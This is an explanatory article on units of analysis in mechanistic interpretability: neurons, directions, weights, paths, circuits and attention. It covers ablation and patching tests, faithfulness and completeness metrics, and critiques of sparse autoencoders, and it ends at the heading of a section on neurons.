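# Which units of analysis best explain neural network behaviour: activations, weights, circuits, paths or attention

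## The parts of a transformer and the tests an explanation must pass

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model consists of millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted until the model predicted text well. Because nobody chose these numbers by hand, engineers can print every one and still not know why the model gave one answer and not another. To find out, a researcher splits the network into parts, proposes what each part does, and tests the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps decomposition, description and validation.

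Much of the field's disagreement is about how to divide a network into parts. Nothing in a network marks where one working part ends and the next begins. A unit of analysis is the kind of part into which a researcher divides a network to explain it. Researchers have explained outputs using single neurons, directions in a layer's activations, weights, the paths along which information flows, circuits built from several parts, and attention patterns. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports more than one of these units, and judging between them requires some knowledge of how a model works and what the usual tests measure.

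### One token's route through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Diagnostic services play an" as an example for Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. English requires a vowel sound after "an", so "essential" can come next but "crucial" cannot.

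The computation starts with a lookup. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the vector for "an" becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

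r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block, m(i) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and r(0) is the embedding. A normalisation step also rescales the vector before each block.

The attention block contains several heads, each of which combines information from several positions. At "an", a head computes an attention pattern, a set of proportions for "an" and the tokens before it that add up to one. The head takes a vector from each position, averages the vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at "an". Its query, key, value and output matrices determine the pattern and the vectors. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. No other component moves information between positions, so any information about "Diagnostic services" in the residual stream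 at "an" came through an attention head.

The MLP block handles each position separately. In its plain form, it multiplies the residual-stream vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, passes each number in it through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. Each coordinate of the longer vector, after the nonlinearity, is a neuron. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's current value, to the residual stream.

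After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at "an" into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives that token's probability. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If "essential" scores 3.0 higher than "crucial", the model gives it about twenty times the probability.

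All the matrices in this account contain weights, or parameters, which are fixed by training and are the same for every input. The residual-stream vectors, neuron values, attention patterns and logits are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. (Many authors call the entries of an attention pattern "attention weights", but they are activations.) An explanation built from activations describes what happened on the inputs someone examined. One built from weights covers every input in principle, but it doesn't show which of the operations the weights permit actually occur on real text.

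Only some coordinates of an activation vector make sense to study alone. The residual stream's individual coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating the stream, and every matrix connected to it to match, would leave every output unchanged. Activations inside an MLP can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such coordinates a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for them. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, instead use the word for any coordinate of any activation vector.

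### One completion, several possible explanations

For each unit, the table gives a claim a researcher might make about the word after "an". The claims are illustrations, not findings.

| Unit | What it is | A possible claim about the word after "an" |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer, after the nonlinearity | This neuron has a high value at "an" and raises the logits of words that begin with a vowel |
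| Direction | A weighted combination of coordinates in an activation vector | The residual stream at "an" points strongly along a "vowel next" direction |
| Weights | Numbers that training fixed | Multiplying the embedding of "an" through these matrices favours vowel-initial words in any sentence |
| Path | One unbroken chain of direct connections (edges) from input to output | The effect runs from the embedding of "an" through one MLP straight to the logits |
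| Circuit | A sparse subgraph of the computation that accounts for one behaviour | These few parts, with the edges between them, are enough to produce the vowel rule |
| Attention pattern | The proportions in which a head mixes information from earlier tokens | At "an", this head draws mostly on "services" and "play" |

Several of these claims can be true at once. A neuron that favours vowel-initial words does so through its weights, and it may lie on a path inside a circuit. But some units explain a given aspect of the completion better than others. The vowel rule depends on the token at the current position, so the model can in principle apply it without moving information between tokens, and Shilov and colleagues account for it with a handful of MLP neurons. Attention matters more in explaining why the model prefers "essential" to "orange", because that preference depends on the earlier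 words.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early interpretability research often began with single neurons, in keeping with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual nerve cell as the functional unit of the nervous system. But many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features (properties of the input that the network represents) than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since activating one feature also registers as slight activation of others. Elhage and colleagues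 argue in the 2022 paper that a network can tolerate this when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs, because few of them are then active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, but adds that frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

Suppose a two-dimensional activation represents three features, A, B and C, along the unit vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a later layer measures each feature by the dot product of the activation with its vector. If only A is active, at strength 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero removes both errors. If B and C are both active at strength 1, the activation is (−1, 0), and B and C each measure 0.5 instead of 1. The first coordinate, taken as a neuron,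 changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning.

### Causal mediators and ablation

Whatever the unit, it is not enough to observe that a part is active when the behaviour occurs. A neuron might have a high value at every "an" because it tracks articles in general, with no effect on the next word. A researcher needs to know whether the part is a mediator, an intermediate variable through which the input affects the output. The 2024 survey by Mueller and colleagues arranges the whole field by the kind of mediator that each study uses, and gives the standard measure of a mediator's influence, the indirect effect:

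IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is a number computed from the output, z is the mediator, z₁ is the value z normally takes on x, and z₂ is a substitute value. The "do" means that the researcher sets z to z₂ and lets everything after it run as usual.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate this with "The teacher" and "The teachers", taking m to be log P("are") minus log P("is"). Suppose m is −2 on "The teacher", and rises to 0.5 when one neuron takes the value that it has on "The teachers". That neuron then has an effect of size 2.5 on the choice of verb. (Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so signs differ between papers.)

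Ablation is an intervention of this sort that aims to delete what a part contributes, and its result depends heavily on the value substituted for the part's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This is simple, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is arbitrary, because later parts may depend on the usual value as a constant offset. They prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the part's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. For example, if every sentence in the set uses different people's names, an attention head's average output loses the particular name but keeps the information that it is a name.

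Patching from another input, or resample ablation, replaces a part's value with the one it takes on another sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts process the landmark, while activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" show which parts process the language. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, like this method because each part only takes values it would really have on some input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists less common variants, which add random noise to the embeddings or insert whichever constant harms the model least.

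Mean ablation and patching can give opposite answers about whether a part matters. Mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling averages the *effects* of many replacements (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). Suppose an activation is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later neuron squares it. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the later neuron outputs 0, which it never does on real text, and the part that produces the activation looks important. Patching inserts +1 or −1, so the later neuron still outputs 1 and the part looks irrelevant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses a stricter rule, under which replacing the value of any supposedly irrelevant part with any other value it takes on the training text must leave the behaviour unchanged. The paper uses mean ablation instead because the stricter rule proved much harder to satisfy.

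Tests also differ in how much they replace. Changing a part's whole output affects everything downstream, changing one edge affects a single receiving part, and changing one path isolates a single chain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes testing every path infeasible.

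Removing a part tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient. A part can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the vowel rule, removing one changes nothing, even though both take part, but restoring one after removing both brings the behaviour back. If the rule needs both neurons, removing either breaks it, and restoring only one after removing both does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates and recommend both removing and restoring parts.

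### Faithfulness, completeness and KL divergence

A circuit contains many parts, so it needs a test of the whole set. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria: a circuit should perform the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), contain everything that the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain nothing superfluous (minimality). Marks and colleagues express faithfulness as a ratio, and Arora and colleagues write completeness in the same form:

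faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, M∖C is the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every part under study ablated. The metric m is usually the average logit difference between a right and a wrong answer.

Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit alone 2.6. Faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2), or about 0.86, so the circuit recovers 86 per cent of the gap. If the model without the circuit scores 0.5, completeness is (0.5 − 0.2) / 2.8, or about 0.11. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because it means that little of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed. A completeness of 0.6 for a faithful circuit would suggest a backup elsewhere in the network. Wang and colleagues' original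 test of completeness instead removes the same subset of parts from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) traces the method used here to doubts about that test, which is unreliable if the researcher tries too few subsets.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some parts work against the right answer and a circuit that omits them scores higher than the model. In the example, a score of 3.4 gives a faithfulness of 1.14. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the parts that help performance, and finding all the parts that affect it in either direction. If the aim is to explain what the model does, 1.14 is as far off as 0.86. The circuit's size also matters, because the entire network trivially has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 but explains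 nothing. Miller and colleagues stress that the score also depends partly on the choice of ablation. For example, if the substitute values keep a sentence's grammar intact, the circuit doesn't have to supply it.

A logit difference ignores all but a few tokens. To compare whole output distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the distribution from the intact model and q the distribution after an ablation, then

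KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · ln[p(t) / q(t)]

with the sum running over every token t. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as q gives low probability to tokens that p favours. With only two possible tokens and p = (0.75, 0.25), a shift to q = (0.5, 0.5) gives about 0.13, and a shift to q = (0.05, 0.95) gives about 1.70. Swapping p and q generally changes the answer, so the order matters. Shilov and colleagues call a group of neurons necessary when removing it produces a large divergence, and sufficient within certain layers when keeping it, while removing nearly all the other neurons there, produces a small one. KL divergence penalises changes in either direction, which deals with the problem of scores above 1, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it also picks up variation that has nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

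### Reproducing, controlling and predicting behaviour

All these scores measure whether an explanation reproduces behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding differently, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. Reproducing, predicting and controlling behaviour are separate tests, but researchers often present evidence that an explanation passes one as if it showed that the explanation passes another.

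Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, those activations contain information about refusal, but changing them may not change the behaviour. If changing them does induce refusal on the prompts tested, the researcher has some control, but still cannot conclude that this is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will work against a new way of tricking the model. Similarly, in the vowel rule example, shifting the activations far enough along some direction might force vowel-initial words after "a", where they are wrong, even if the model never uses that direction when it completes ordinary sentences.

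Prediction requires more than either. For example, one explanation of a group of neurons might be that they promote words *spelled* with an initial vowel, and another that they promote words *pronounced* with one. Both fit "essential" and "important", but they lead to different predictions for "hour" and "university". A faithfulness of 1 on prompts that never call for words like the last two would not show which explanation is right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns the explanations that language models give of their own answers, defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An explanation can be faithful in this sense and score badly on the ratio above, or the reverse.

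McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test each of the three demands separately in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replace a network's internal vectors with vectors from an equation and check whether the output stays the same. They also edit the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" describes the lawyer, and check whether the network responds as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". To test prediction, they fit the equation to sentences in which "scientist" is never the subject, then apply it to sentences in which "scientist" is the subject.

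## The case against interpreting activations in isolation

Most mechanistic research starts with activations. A researcher runs a model on a large body of text, records the vectors that one layer produces, and looks for a way to divide those vectors into meaningful parts. Critics object when the researcher chooses the parts using only that layer's activations, without considering the weights that produced them or what later layers do with them.

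Three common methods fit that description. The simplest treats each neuron as a part. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. It can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't list features in superposition. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can list such features, and most of the recent argument is about SAEs.

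### How a sparse autoencoder divides a layer

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps, for an activation vector x, as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has one entry for each latent, and the function σ makes most of the entries zero and the rest positive. Each latent also has a fixed direction, which is a column of the matrix W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by that latent's entry in f, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce

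loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents become active or take larger values, and λ sets the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. Some designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. In these SAEs, about 35 to 44 latents were active on an average token.

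To find out what a latent responds to, researchers read the passages on which it is most active, or have a language model read them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that an SAE needs to be trained only once to yield millions of candidate features, and that these can include concepts nobody thought to look for, because nobody has to name a concept in advance. But the training loss depends only on the activation x, so training gives the SAE no information about which parts of x the model goes on to use.

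### Features of the activations and features of the model

The general argument against interpreting activations in isolation rests on a distinction between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations are those that best describe the statistics of a layer's vectors, such as the set that encodes those vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are those around which its computation is organised. One way to define features of the model precisely is to treat each feature as a node, draw an arrow wherever one feature helps to compute another, and choose the features that give the simplest graph of the whole model.

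Critics see no reason to expect the features found in a model's activations to match the features the model uses, though they might. They argue that activations contain structure the model never uses, and that the model's computation has structure that no single layer's activations reveal. If both premises hold, a method that takes in only activations will return features of the activations without showing which ones the model uses. A researcher who then traces how these features interact may find a complicated pattern even if the model's own organisation is simple. Critics support the premises with four invented examples, and most of the experimental evidence bears on at least one of these examples.

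### Structure that the model never uses

Activations can contain structure that comes from the data and that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model adds two numbers, x and y. In all the data y happens to equal x³ − x, but the model doesn't exploit this and would add any other pair just as well. A researcher who studies the activations of a layer that carries both numbers will find this curve and may mistake it for a fact about the model. Real text has far more regularities than a finite model can learn to use, and activations inherit many of them because they are functions of the text.

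*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a short calculation to show how sparse structure in a layer's input can carry through to its output. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, written Dz, where most entries of z are near zero. Multiplying it by a matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse z but different directions. This is true even if W is random, so an SAE may find sparse, readable structure after a layer that has learned nothing.

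Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had noise with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and used each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. Labels for random networks often did about as well as labels for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test can produce low scores.

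One measure did separate trained from random networks. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random ones they responded to only one or a few. Earlier researchers, working with chess games, also found that SAEs extract considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. So Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs miss what training adds. Their result means that even if people can read the latents, that alone doesn't show the network learned to compute with them.

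The meaning people assign to a direction also depends on the text they use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model, and examined single coordinates of its final-layer vector, which they call neurons. For coordinate 221, the top-scoring sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top-scoring and which were random. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-scoring sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14 per cent of the random sets. Each neuron showed, on average,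 about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's representations. BERT places similar sentences near one another, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along *any* direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. They found some directions with a consistent meaning across collections, but the top sentences from one collection aren't enough to identify them.

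Defenders of activation methods reply that researchers can filter out unused structure by changing each candidate feature and discarding it if the output stays the same. This would remove the curve in the first example, since the addition doesn't depend on it. Proposing some wrong features does little harm if a later test rules them out. But an intervention can have the expected effect for the wrong reason.

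*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows how patching activations can produce the expected output without changing the unit that normally produces it. In a version of the paper's toy example, a network copies its input x. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Only unit 3 carries x to the output. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Patching a genuine feature would give the same output, but here unit 3 hasn't changed. The patch has used the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2, which the network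 never normally uses.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give something to someone. The right next word is "Mary". They searched the hidden layer of one MLP for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, although patching the entire hidden layer didn't reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, falling from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the other name.

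In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check also rejects sound directions. In the toy network, unit 3 alone is the correct direction, and patching it gives 5. But the output weights cancel part of that direction too, and without that part the output is only 1.8. They add that the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2 per cent of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure rather than the discovery of an illusory one. Their objection weakens the check as a general test for illusions, but it does not refute the calculation with units 1 and 2. A successful intervention on one layer therefore needs support from evidence about what later components normally read.

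### One layer, many dictionaries

Even if the model uses the structure an SAE finds, the SAE may divide it differently than the model does. The critics' second example is a curve that winds through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents can cover it by giving each latent a tiny segment. SAEs on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer do something like this for a token's position in the text. The model might instead represent the curve with 100 directions, coarsely along most of its length and finely on the few stretches where later layers need precision. Only those later layers determine where the fine stretches are, so the activations don't contain enough information to recover how the model divides the curve.

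The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The broad latent may also survive but fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, an effect known as absorption. In Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), an SAE with 512 latents had one for the initial letter "a" that was active on 96 per cent of cases beginning with "ab" and 99 per cent of those beginning with "as". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the figures were 24 and 39 per cent, because more specific latents had taken over. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives both effects from the dictionary-learning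 objective, which would make them products of the method rather than properties of the network, but the paper tests its conditions only on pairs and subsets of features.

Leask and colleagues ask whether any SAE yields *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents duplicated what the smaller SAE already had and made its reconstruction worse. Others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE.

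"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, to rebuild the 49,152 latent directions of another SAE. The second SAE used an average of four latents to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of such pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The pieces explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from exact.

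These experiments can't show how far an SAE is from the true features, because nobody knows what the true features of GPT-2 are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43 per cent, and almost all of them when every direction was equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right dictionary. Success at editing a model's behaviour doesn't establish this either. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues held some SAEs' directions or firing patterns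 at or near random starting values, and these SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

Peng and colleagues offer the best recent evidence on the other side. They start from a theorem. Suppose a sparse dictionary describes every activation exactly, and its features occur in all combinations and at many different strengths. Then no other dictionary can be sparser, and any smaller one must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. From related results, they predict that a small SAE will learn the most common of these "atomic" features, and that larger SAEs will keep them and add rarer ones.

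They tested the prediction on two text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector, using SAEs with up to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for PCA. The latent for initial "a" also recovered in the largest SAEs. Its dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents caused much of the splitting.

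This contradicts part of what Leask and colleagues found. Both groups expect small SAEs to miss features, but they disagree about whether the latents of large SAEs are compounds. The answer may depend on sparsity. Peng and colleagues let the number of active latents rise from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, while in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs it stayed close to 40 at most sizes. The theorem may also not carry over to real networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees for dictionary learning require features to occur in well-spread combinations, a condition that network activations violate, and lists recovering a network's features as an open problem.

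Stability across SAEs is evidence that dictionaries aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a model uses the features, since a regularity in the text could produce the same stable latents. An embedding is also a model's final output, so there are no later layers where we could look for that use.

### Red squares and grammatical roles

In the third example, later layers read an object's colour (red or blue) and its shape (square or circle) separately, and the activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. An SAE with four latents can assign them to red, blue, square and circle, so that two are active on every input. It can also assign them to red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, so that only one is active. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the vectors have length 1 and the colour vectors are at right angles to the shape vectors, the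 usual penalty (the sum of the entries of f) is 2 for the separate latents and about 1.41 for the merged ones. Training therefore favours "red square", although the model uses "red" and "square". Changing λ doesn't help, because the merged latents have the lower penalty at any value.

SAEs don't always merge features. If each input had three active features of one kind and three of another, an SAE would need six active latents to represent them separately, but nine to represent them as merged pairs. The critics accept this, but reply that even then the sparser description may not be the one the model uses. Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the merged dictionary, because it assumes that every combination of features occurs, and in the colour example nothing is both red and blue.

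Some defenders of SAEs question whether the difference matters. A person who learns that the model represents red squares and red circles has learned something true in human terms, and can add up the effects of those two latents on a later feature to get the effect of red. On this view, an SAE can be useful for translating activations into concepts even if it doesn't preserve how the model organises them. Critics answer that the raw coordinates of the activation vector also contain everything, with no reconstruction error, and that the whole job of a decomposition is to work out how the model uses them. The defenders are right that a list of concepts is much easier to work with than a list of raw coordinates, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know which concepts are present. It can fall short for prediction, however. A researcher who knows that the model reads shape separately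 can predict that it will treat a green square as a square, whereas the four merged latents give no guidance.

Sentences raise the same problem in a more serious form. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks instead multiply each word, or *filler*, by a vector for its *role*, such as subject or object, and add up the products. Take cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of a filler by every entry of its role gives a small grid of numbers, and the sums for the two nouns are

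cats as subject, dogs as object: [1 3; 2 1]

dogs as subject, cats as object: [3 1; 1 2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Adding the word vectors alone gives (4, 3) both times. In the full proposal, one further matrix, the same for all inputs, turns the grid into a vector of the network's own size.

A dictionary of independent directions could represent word order by giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separate latents. With 80 nouns and two roles, that takes 160 unrelated latents, while the multiplicative scheme needs 82 vectors. McCoy and colleagues' test on unseen pairs, such as "scientist" as subject, can distinguish the two schemes. If the network stored each pair as a separate unit, the equation could do no better on unseen pairs than placing the leftover fillers at random. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, the equation did substantially better than random placement on the five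 tasks in logic, code and language, but not on the sixth, in arithmetic.

McCoy and colleagues also distinguished what activations contain from what the model uses. In one experiment they trained a new network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that the language model uses the information. They therefore also edited the vectors inside GPT-OSS. Across 31 kinds of edit to a word or its role, the model responded as intended 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

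This is strong evidence that a plain list of directions leaves out something that affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence against studying activations in general, because McCoy and colleagues studied activations too. They succeeded by assuming the right kind of structure beforehand, choosing the possible roles for each task, and checking the result against the model's behaviour. Their method doesn't show how the network builds these vectors or how later layers take them apart.

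### A direction that only the weights pick out

The fourth example concerns the intermediate steps of a calculation. Suppose an MLP has to compute x² using three neurons with the values ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights are 1, 2 and 2. The output equals x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and is close to x² in between.

| x | Hidden vector | Output, using weights (1, 2, 2) | Reading along (1, 1, 0.52) |
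|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 5.52 |

The network's output depends only on the hidden vector's component along (1, 2, 2). Moving along (2, −1, 0), for example from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 0, 0), leaves the output at 4. But PCA on the hidden vectors for x = 1, 2 and 3 gives a first component of about (1, 1, 0.52). That component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, yet it points 27 degrees away from (1, 2, 2), and projections onto it aren't proportional to the squares of x.

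If the output weights were (1, 0, 0), the network would return x itself for these inputs, and its hidden activations would be the same. Two networks that compute different functions can therefore have identical activations at a layer, and no analysis of those activations alone can determine which function the network computes.

In a network this small, anyone can read the answer off the output weights. The critics' realistic version has an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions at once, using ten neurons for each, and writes the results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. Each function occupies ten dimensions of the hidden layer, which overlap with those of other functions, and perhaps only one direction in that ten-dimensional space matters downstream. An SAE might find many latents that look meaningful and are active on roughly the right inputs, but few would line up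 with the directions that the next matrix uses. Defenders reply that such latents would still accurately indicate that the calculation was happening, and they doubt that real dictionaries contain enough of them to swamp the rest.

A more constructive response is to give the method information about the rest of the model. In the x² network, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden layer is (1, 2, 2) for every input, so a method that used gradients would find the right direction immediately. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and train the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original one, while still penalising active latents. Training then no longer rewards the SAE for reconstructing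 parts of the activation that don't affect the output.

In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, an ordinary SAE needed about 69 active latents per token to keep the model's prediction loss within 0.145 of the original. An end-to-end SAE achieved nearly the same with 27.5. This supports the critics' diagnosis, since it implies that the ordinary SAE used much of its capacity to represent structure with little influence on the output. However, the end-to-end SAE's inserted vectors produced very different activations in later layers, so the model may have produced the right output through computations it doesn't normally use, much as in the subspace illusion. Braun and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps later activations close to their usual values. That version needed about 37 active latents and followed the original computation much more closely. Both kinds of end-to-end SAE took two to three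 and a half times as long to train as an ordinary one.

Transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, also use more of the computation. The critics consider both approaches steps in the right direction, but doubt that the standard version of either solves the problem. If a layer only rotates the curve from the first example, a transcoder can still divide the curve into segments before and after the rotation, even though the model doesn't use those segments. If colour and shape pass through several layers, "red square" remains the sparser description in all of them.

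The critics also concede that their examples show that activation-only methods can go wrong but not how often they do in real models, and that a rough decomposition might be a useful first step for later work to correct. Activations are still worth studying, because the weights of a classifier that separates A from B don't reveal what A and B are, and one has to run the model on real inputs to find out. But the critics maintain that a good decomposition will very probably need information about how the model computes, whether from other layers, gradients or the weights.

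## Neurons and small groups of neurons

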